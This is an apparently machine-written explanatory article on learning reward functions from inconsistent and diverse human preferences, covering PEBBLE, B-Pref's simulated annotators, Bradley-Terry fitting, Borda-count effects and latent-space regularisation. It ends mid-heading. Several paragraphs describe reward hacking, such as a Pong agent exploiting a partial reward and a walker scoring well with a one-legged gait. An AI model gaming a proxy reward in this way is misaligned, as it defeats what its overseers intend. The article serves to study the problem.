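# Learning reward functions from inconsistent and diverse human preferences with latent-space regularisation

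## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent without a hand-written measure of success. An annotator (a person, a script or another model) picks the better of two short stretches of the agent's behaviour. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such choices to score any behaviour, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score highly. Annotators make mistakes, contradict themselves and want different things, and a reward model fitted to their choices can give scores that change widely from one round of training to the next.

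Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, proposed using latent-space regularisation to learn from inconsistent and diverse preferences, and tested it on simulated robots. Their reward model first converts its input into an internal vector, and a penalty during training keeps the distribution of these vectors close to a fixed one. Researchers now use related penalties in reward models for language models.

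### Why not write the reward by hand

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, chooses an action according to its policy, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Somebody has to write the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well on the approximation but isn't what the person wanted. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, made the same point about book summaries, whose quality is hard to express as a number.

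People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't specify or demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues found that people also give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. On simulated robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores even when both came from an oracle, a simulated annotator that always answers according to the true reward. This was probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much.

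Training can take thousands of hours of experience, so paying a person to judge every step would be far too expensive. The reward model scores steps in the annotator's place. In the 2017 experiments, annotators gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

### The loop, as PEBBLE runs it

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, turned this scheme into an algorithm that both Park and colleagues and Xue and colleagues later took as their base. It starts without any annotator. For 10,000 time steps the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, because clips of an untrained agent moving at random are hard to judge and show little variety. Then the loop begins:

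1. The algorithm draws two segments from the agent's recorded behaviour. A segment is a run of H consecutive states and actions; H was 50 in the locomotion tasks and 10 in the robotic manipulation tasks.
2. The annotator says which segment is better. The label y is (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.
3. The algorithm stores both segments and the label in a dataset alongside all earlier answers.
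4. Training refits the reward model to that dataset.
5. The new reward model rescores every step in the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the policy on the rescored experience while the agent gathers more. In the locomotion tasks the next round of questions comes after 20,000 time steps, or roughly 20 episodes.

PEBBLE introduced the fifth step. Christiano and colleagues had used learning algorithms that train only on fresh experience, which work better when the reward changes but need a lot of experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience, so scores from an outdated reward model would distort its training. In a test on a simulated four-legged walker, rescoring the buffer improved performance significantly, and the initial exploration improved it further.

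With 1,400 answers from an oracle, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The researchers judged the clips themselves in both cases, and nobody ran the two methods side by side on that task, so the ratio is only a rough indication of progress.

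### From choices to numbers

A comparison contains no number, so the method needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score of the state and action at step t. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}$$

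Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring one segment equal the difference between the two summed rewards. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the annotator made:

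$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \,\right]$$

Here y(0) and y(1) are the two entries of the label, and the average runs over the stored comparisons.

Suppose the scores of $\sigma^1$ sum to 5 and those of $\sigma^0$ to 3. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers $\sigma^1$ is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If the annotator chooses $\sigma^1$, the loss is −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If $\sigma^1$ is better but the annotator picks $\sigma^0$ by mistake, the loss is −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13. How strongly a label affects the gap during training depends on the slope of the loss, which has size 0.12 for the right label and 0.88 for the wrong one. The mistake therefore has about seven times the effect. The slope for a wrong label grows with the gap, so mistakes on easy comparisons distort the fit most.

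Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. Under that assumption, the loss for the wrong label in the example is 1.85, and the loss for any single label cannot exceed about 3.0 (again by simple arithmetic). PEBBLE's loss function does not include this assumption.

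The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Sums of 15 and 13 would give the same probability and the same loss as 5 and 3. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and a score of −0.3 does not mean that a behaviour is bad. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have mean zero and a constant standard deviation before they trained the policy.

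The scale is less arbitrary, since doubling both sums would raise the prediction from 0.88 to 0.98. But if the labels never contradict one another, larger gaps between the sums always fit better, so the loss alone doesn't limit the scale. PEBBLE applies a tanh function at the output to keep each step's reward between −1 and 1.

A label also covers a whole segment without identifying which steps made it better, so the network has to infer this from many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues still found longer clips more useful than single frames because they give context, although each frame in a long clip contributed less.

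### How errors spread

A learned reward is a proxy for a standard that nobody has written down. Training pushes the policy towards behaviours that the proxy scores too highly, even when its scores are right on average. For example, suppose that a hundred behaviours are equally good and that the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average out to roughly zero across the hundred, but training leads the policy to the highest-scoring behaviour, whose expected error is about +2.5.

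Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the reward model but does worse by the standard the model is meant to represent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable in principle. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether the policy that training produces does well or badly.

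Other definitions of reward hacking use the size of the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as the proxy reward far exceeding the true reward for some state and action. When rewards are learned from comparisons, this test is meaningful only after both rewards are put on a common scale with the same zero. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) avoids this problem by using the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the behaviour of a base policy. Optimising the proxy can then break the correlation, because the new policy visits situations where it never held.

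Christiano and colleagues saw this happen even with error-free labels. In one test, they collected an oracle's comparisons only at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's behaviour fix this, so the method collects them throughout training.

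However, because one network produces all the scores, each refit can also change the scores of behaviour that the new comparisons never showed, so the policy has to learn from rewards that keep changing. Most of these changes are corrections when the labels are accurate, but when labels conflict, the scores may shift according to whose answers arrived last. Xue and colleagues attribute the collapse of learning under inconsistent feedback to such fluctuations, amplified by policy optimisation. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) documented the failure in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated annotators, where PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often performed poorly once annotators could give wrong labels.

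### Encoder, latent space and KL divergence

PEBBLE's reward model is a plain network with three layers of 256 units that takes a state and an action and outputs a score. Xue and colleagues split the reward model into an encoder, which turns the input into a vector z, and a decoder, which turns z into a reward. The space in which z lies is called the latent space.

The design comes from the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), where the decoder reconstructs the input instead of scoring it. In both, the encoder gives each input a Gaussian distribution over vectors, with a mean μ and a spread σ in every dimension. The model draws a vector z by adding noise of spread σ to μ. The decoder can easily tell two inputs apart when their means are well separated and their spreads are small, but mostly cannot when their distributions overlap heavily.

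Regularisation is anything added to training to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in the network, and tuned the penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. Latent-space regularisation penalises the encoder's output instead. The penalty grows as the distribution of z gets further from a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

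KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, in units called nats. For an encoder whose J latent dimensions vary independently, measured against a standard Gaussian, Kingma and Welling give an exact formula, written here as a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every dimension. In a single dimension, moving the mean to 1 raises the penalty to 0.5 nats and moving it to 2 raises it to 2 nats, while halving the spread at mean 0 raises it to 0.32 nats. Moving the mean away from 0 and narrowing the spread both make an input easier to recognise, and both therefore increase the penalty.

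KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.81 nats from the standard Gaussian to the one with half the spread, but 0.32 nats in the other direction. *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) derives, step by step, the general formula from which these figures follow. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, but it is not a true distance because it is asymmetric.

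An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task whose outputs the algorithm combines, so that one model's errors have less effect on the result. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on a different random resample of the comparisons and averaged the normalised scores. They also used disagreement between the models to choose which pairs to ask about, but this made performance worse in some tasks. PEBBLE uses an ensemble of three reward models.

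### Labels, standards and intentions

A label is one recorded answer. It is based on the annotator's standard, which is their own idea of what counts as better. That standard may differ from what people intend the agent to do.

A simulated walking robot in the PEBBLE experiments shows how far the last two can diverge. When trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, it learned to walk on one leg and still reached the maximum score. An oracle applying that reward would have made no labelling errors, yet it would have rated the one-legged gait as highly as possible. Lee and colleagues judged 200 pairs of clips themselves, and the robot trained on those judgments walked on two legs.

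Answers that depart from the official standard can even help. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on the game's score struggled because they rarely overtook another car by chance. Human annotators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers scored higher. Some of those answers would presumably count as errors if checked against the score alone.

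Most experiments with simulated annotators measure success against the true reward that generated the labels. B-Pref, for instance, divides the return of the agent trained on the learned reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A high ratio shows that the method recovered the true reward despite bad labels, but these experiments don't test whether that reward was the right standard.

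Real annotators may also judge by different standards. Park and colleagues note that some domains have no single true reward function and need a different one for each user. Two annotators can then give opposite labels to the same pair of segments and both be correct. If annotators split evenly, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a probability of 0.5 and a reward gap of zero, which is also what the model would learn from people who saw no difference between the segments. If three in four prefer one segment, the fitted gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, which represents a mild preference that perhaps none of them holds.

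## Error, inconsistency and real disagreement

The right remedy for conflicting labels depends on why they conflict. When three in four annotators prefer one segment to another, the fitted reward gap is the same whatever the fourth's reason for disagreeing. If the fourth made a mistake, the gap is too small for a preference that everyone shares, but if the disagreement is real, the fitted reward goes against what a quarter of them want.

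### Why labels conflict

Suppose that several people compare clips of a simulated robot learning to walk. Their labels can conflict for five reasons:

- Random error is a slip, such as pressing the wrong key or misjudging a close call. The same annotator would often answer correctly on a second attempt.
- Systematic error pushes an annotator's answers away from their own standard in the same direction every time. A short-sighted annotator judges a clip by how it ends and overlooks a stumble at the start. Repeating the question brings the same wrong answer.
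- Self-contradiction occurs when no single ordering of the clips fits one person's answers. The person may give opposite answers to the same pair on different days, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Adversarial labels are deliberately false. An annotator may want to sabotage the robot, or to pull the reward model towards a particular result.
- Real disagreement arises between people who each answer correctly by their own standard. One wants the robot to walk fast and another wants it to walk smoothly.

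Real disagreement can make pooled labels look self-contradictory even when there is no label noise and each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three clips from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat all of these cases as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a preference but is missing from the reward model's input. An option has utility u(a, z), where a is the option as given to the reward model and z is the hidden context, which may be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a random fluctuation in their judgment. One theorem can therefore cover many situations, but it can't be used to tell whether a preference was a mistake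 or a sincere view.

### B-Pref's simulated annotators

The 2021 benchmark B-Pref simulates several kinds of error with a single procedure. Every simulated annotator has access to the true reward r and answers a question about two segments in four steps:

1. If the total reward of both segments is below a skip threshold, the annotator declines to answer and the algorithm discards the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an equality threshold, the annotator calls a tie.
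3. Otherwise the annotator draws a preference at random, with the probability given below.
4. With probability ε, the annotator reports the opposite of that preference.

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

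This is the Bradley–Terry model with two additions. One is the rationality β, which multiplies the reward gap. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β increases, the probability of picking the better segment approaches 1. With β = 1, the annotator picks the worse segment 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and less than 1% of the time when it is 5.

The discount γ makes the annotator short-sighted. The last step of a segment counts in full, and each earlier step counts γ times as much as the one after it. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight.

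Lee and colleagues defined six annotators. Five of them change one setting of the oracle.

| Annotator | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the segment with more true reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and rarely on easy ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Answers one question in ten wrongly, however easy it is |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the segment |
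| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Declines to compare two poor segments |

The two thresholds rise as the agent improves, because each is a tenth of the average reward the current policy earns over the length of a segment.

PEBBLE did poorly mainly with Stoc and Mistake, the annotators that can give wrong answers at random. On a four-legged walking task, it did better with Equal or Skip than with the oracle, which never errs. One likely reason, at least for Equal, is that the oracle picks a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, so the reward model learns a difference that barely exists.

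All six annotators use the same true reward. B-Pref therefore tests robustness to error, and has no annotators who want different things.

### What random flips do to a reward

Suppose that an annotator would prefer A to B with probability P, and that a fraction ε of the answers then flip at random. A recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the answer did not flip, or preferred B and it did:

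$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

When ε is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so a higher P still gives a higher P′, and any P above 0.5 gives a P′ above 0.5. When ε is 0.5, P′ is 0.5 for every pair, and when ε is above 0.5, a higher P gives a lower P′.

Larger reward gaps shrink more. With ε = 0.1, a true gap of 2 appears as 1.42 and a gap of 5 appears as 2.14. No pair can appear further apart than ln 9, or about 2.20, because at least a tenth of the labels favour the worse option.

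This distortion also stops the gaps from adding up. Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, so that A beats C by 4. After the flips, the log-odds are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. No three scores can reproduce them, because the first two add up to about 2.8, not 2.05. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of options. The total is zero for every triangle if and only if Bradley–Terry scores exist. Cyclic preferences fail this test, but preferences with a consistent order can fail it too, as in this example.

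So uniform flips do little lasting harm when labels are plentiful, but much more when labels are scarce. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to find the majority grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4 as with no flips. PEBBLE usually uses a few hundred or a few thousand labels, with one answer per pair, so a flexible network can fit individual mistakes instead of averaging over them. The argument also fails for feature-dependent noise, because flips concentrated on one kind of segment can reverse the majority there.

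Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing as a remedy. It replaces each label y with 0.9y + 0.05, which trains the network towards 95% confidence instead of certainty. This is the flip formula with ε = 0.05. The gains were marginal across five runs on the Walker task, with the Mistake annotator answering 500 questions.

The slope of the loss may explain why. If the reward model gives a gap of 5 and the label is wrong, the slope is 0.99 without smoothing and 0.94 with it, so the mistake distorts the fit almost as much as before. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which changes the predicted probability instead of the label and reduces the slope in this example to 0.11. B-Pref's result is therefore evidence against softening the labels, but weaker evidence about modelling the mistakes.

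### One split, several explanations

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour A and 40% favour B. Everyone may prefer A but answer wrongly 40% of the time, or 40% of people may prefer B and nobody makes mistakes. A mixture of error and disagreement could also produce this split. By the flip formula, it would result from a 10% error rate with 37.5% of people preferring B, or a 20% error rate with a third preferring B. Or everyone may find the options nearly equal and choose almost at random because they have to pick one.

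Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help distinguish error from disagreement. If nine in ten labels come from flawless annotators with reward r, and one in ten from flawless annotators who want the exact opposite, the labels have the same distribution as those of B-Pref's Mistake annotator, who wants r and errs one time in ten. A reward model that ignores the minority labels would correct errors in the second case but discard real preferences in the first.

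Two papers treat disagreement as a problem of interpretation. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether an observed split reflects lasting differences between people, ties that annotators were forced to break, or both. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale for preference uncertainty but does not assume that the scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from vague tasks or legitimate differences.

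Knowing who gave each label helps distinguish error from disagreement if people answer more than once. Under the first explanation, where everyone prefers A and errs 40% of the time, a person asked twice gives the same answer 52% of the time. Someone who really prefers B gives the same answer every time. Models with a latent variable for each annotator rely on these patterns. We can't identify systematic error this way, though, because short-sighted annotators answer as consistently as those who really disagree.

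Asking people to rank three options can distinguish populations that pairwise comparisons can't, even when the labels are anonymous. If half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A, or if everyone guesses. Full rankings tell the first two cases apart because everyone puts B in the middle in the first case and C in the middle in the other.

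### Bradley–Terry fitting as an election

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. In reward modelling, an option's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels assigns rewards that rank options in the same order as their Borda counts.

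The theorem assumes a finite set of options, questions that draw every pair equally often, unlimited labels, and a reward model that can give each option any score. The proof rests on the condition that holds where the loss is lowest. Leaving out an optional penalty on large scores, it is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \hat P(a,c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) \quad \text{for every option } a$$

Here p(a, c) is the share of labels that prefer a to c, and P̂(a, c) is the share the fitted model predicts. Each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins in total. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more actual wins must get a higher score.

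Uniform flips do not change this ranking, because they shrink every Borda count towards one half by the same factor. Suppose instead that nobody makes a mistake but annotators disagree, with 55% ranking A, B, C and 45% ranking B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count is 0.55. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.725. C's count is 0.225. B gets the highest reward although a majority prefers A to B.

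Solving the fitting condition for these numbers puts B about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first option | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about all three pairs, and it predicts the wrong majority for A against B. Unlimited data would not correct this, because no set of scores matches the first column. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that in such cases the fitted model is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in KL divergence.

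A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the Borda count's failure to select such a winner among the known weaknesses that reward models inherit. But B is not clearly a bad choice, because it is everyone's first or second preference, while A comes last for 45% of the people. The problem is that developers may adopt the Borda count unintentionally by minimising a standard loss.

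The fitted ranking also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. The fit puts A above B by 0.20 if C never appears. Once C is included, the same condition implies that the fit ranks A above B only when annotators see that pair more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the options come from the agent's behaviour, so the mix of comparisons changes as the policy changes. Candidates in an election form a fixed list, and the 2026 survey cites Dai and Fleisig (2024) on this difference.

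Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, derive how large a group must be before the pooled reward completely matches its ordering. By their formula, the group in the example above would need two-thirds of the labels, so 55% is not enough. They also trained a reward model on simulated control tasks in which one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model over-rewarded the behaviour that group favoured, but it still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour because all the groups agreed on that.

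Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counting also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the 55% who favour A pretend to rank A, C, B. The counts become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, so A wins. A overtakes B once just under two-thirds of this group lie. These labels are adversarial, yet each false answer looks like an ordinary opinion about B and C, and the liars answer every question about A truthfully.

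### Weak majorities and strong minorities

With only two options, the Borda count reduces to majority rule, and the majority may have only a weak preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the chatbot were trained with a reward model based on all users' choices, it would mention the grant less. Most users would gain a little, while students who need the grant to afford university would lose a great deal.

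Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gains users 1.2 units on average. But 80% of the labels are against mentioning it, so its fitted reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, lower than the reward for leaving it out. This difference would be the same whether the 20% gained 1 unit or 1,000.

A binary label doesn't record such amounts, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from these labels in every case. In their proof, option A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first of two populations, option B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, and in the second it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. B is therefore better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second, but the labels split evenly in both.

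Borda count can rank options incorrectly even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. In another of their examples, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average utility and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, which gives B a higher Borda count than A.

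They also show that pooling is harmless, under mild conditions, if each option's utility varies around its average with independent, identically distributed deviations. The fitted order then matches the order of average utilities. This assumption reasonably describes fluctuating judgment, but it fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other content.

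One advantage of ignoring intensity is that nobody gains influence by having extreme preferences. The Borda count does this by, in effect, replacing each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile rank among all the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Some datasets ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three common ways to use these ratings. Developers can require a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, give those comparisons more weight in the loss, or turn the ratings into probabilities, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. In each case, the developer has to pick the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds that divide the range of reward gaps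 into grades from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

Grades could have shown that the low-income students felt strongly. But different people's grades would not be directly comparable, since one annotator's "significantly better" may mean no more than another's "slightly better".

### Learning a distribution of rewards

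Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context. The reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each option instead of one number. In the mean-and-variance version, option a has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance v, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

$$P[a \succ b] = F\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{v_a + v_b}}\right)$$

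where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Training again minimises the cross-entropy loss. If labels on an option conflict however often it comes up, a large variance fits them better than any single score. A second, categorical version spreads the probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

The variance here stands for hidden context, and should remain however many labels the model gets. That distinguishes it from the disagreement within an ensemble, which mostly reflects a shortage of data. To summarise a whole dataset, the paper uses r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible input explains:

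$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a] + \mathbb{E}[v_a]}$$

A synthetic test used options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a value equal to its number for everyone. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its number. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count instead of the average. Calculating the Borda count puts option 1.0, the best on average, level with option 0.45. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

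The main experiment, from 2023, used the language model Llama-2-7B and HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators had judged one part of the dataset for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The prompts alone largely indicated which objective applied, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The method detected the conflict without being given the objective used for each label.

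The categorical version gave r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets. The datasets rank in the same order as before, but the values differ so much that r² is useful only for comparisons within one version.

They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. Ranking answers by the mean of the categorical distribution raised that share to 32.1%. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of the distribution, which penalises answers with high variance, cut it to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% for both ways of ranking, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

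These results show that the variance carries useful information under conditions arranged to produce a strong conflict. The test scored fixed pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot on the new rewards. Ranking answers by the bottom of the distribution also effectively gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least. This suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm, but it could suppress information about the Pell Grant, which most users in the example would rather not see. The model has no information about whose labels conflict, so high variance may come from careless annotators as easily as from a divided public.

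### How often annotators agree

People contradict themselves often enough to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked before, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. These ten preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). If the judgements differ only because each one flips independently at a constant rate, that rate is 20%, twice the rate of B-Pref's Mistake annotator. The sample is small, and some people may have changed their minds.

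A constant error rate describes the participants poorly. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". In this they resemble the Stoc annotator, who errs mainly on close pairs.

Agreement between people varies with the task and the number of possible answers. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports almost 80% agreement between pairs of human annotators on 300 samples, with ties allowed, and cites 60–75% as the usual range. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels for answers that tested social intelligence. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, exactly two agreed on 52.54%, and all three chose different labels on 8.29%. Random guessing would have produced 6.25%, 56.25% and 37.5%, respectively. The reported shares imply that two annotators picked at random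 would have agreed about 57% of the time, although the paper describes the level of consistency as high.

Labels from language models agree with one another more than labels from people do. In the TaP comparison, agreement among model annotators was consistently above 90%. Replacing people with models therefore gives more consistent labels, but some of the conflict it removes may have been real disagreement between people.

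Disagreement is most damaging when a prompt has several good answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between these estimates and a widely used reward model's scores was 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several.

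To narrow the difference, Padmakumar and colleagues sampled ten votes on each training pair from Llama-3 70B and required a larger reward gap where the votes were closer to unanimous. The correlation rose to 0.626 for prompts with several correct answers and barely changed for prompts with a single correct answer. Ten votes from one language model are a doubtful substitute for votes from ten people, and Padmakumar and colleagues call the evidence for such substitution mixed.

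Newer reward models still have difficulty predicting personal preferences. In the 2026 memory study, pretrained reward models given a user's stored memories predicted that user's strong preferences with a mean accuracy of 58.8%. A model trained on other participants' judgments reached 72.8%.

Many datasets are filtered to remove disagreements before training starts. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared outputs using written criteria, and the developers removed the 15% of samples on which the annotators reached no consensus. The reported Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The memory study kept 821 judgments after quality checks but used only the 291 strong preferences to train and test its model, because the weak ones were so inconsistent. This kind of filtering removes both careless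 answers and pairs on which careful people disagree.

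## Holding the reward model's latent space close to a fixed distribution

Xue and colleagues keep every label, including the contested ones that filtering would remove before training. They limit how well the reward model can distinguish one piece of behaviour from another. They change only the reward model, so their method can be used with PEBBLE or any similar algorithm.

### From a state and an action to a reward

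The encoder consists of two small networks that read the state and the action. One outputs a mean vector μ with K entries, and the other outputs a K × K covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread. The model draws a latent vector z from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and the decoder turns z into a reward for that one step. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \phi\,\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_s, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big]$$

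Here $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the cross-entropy loss on the labels, p(z | s, a) is the encoder's Gaussian, and r(z) is the reference distribution, a standard Gaussian (the letter r has nothing to do with reward here). The constraint strength φ sets how much the KL term counts. With a full covariance matrix, the KL divergence for one step is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^\top\mu + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - K - \ln\det\Sigma\right)$$

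which reduces to Kingma and Welling's formula when the latent dimensions vary independently. The labels affect both the encoder and the decoder, but the KL term affects only the encoder.

Xue and colleagues rescore each batch of past experience just before the policy learns from it, whereas PEBBLE rescores the whole replay buffer after each refit of the reward model. Their algorithm draws the latent variable z at random, so the same step can get a slightly different reward each time. The full method also trains several reward models and gives more weight to those whose latent distribution is further from the fixed distribution.

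### Why the correction is indirect

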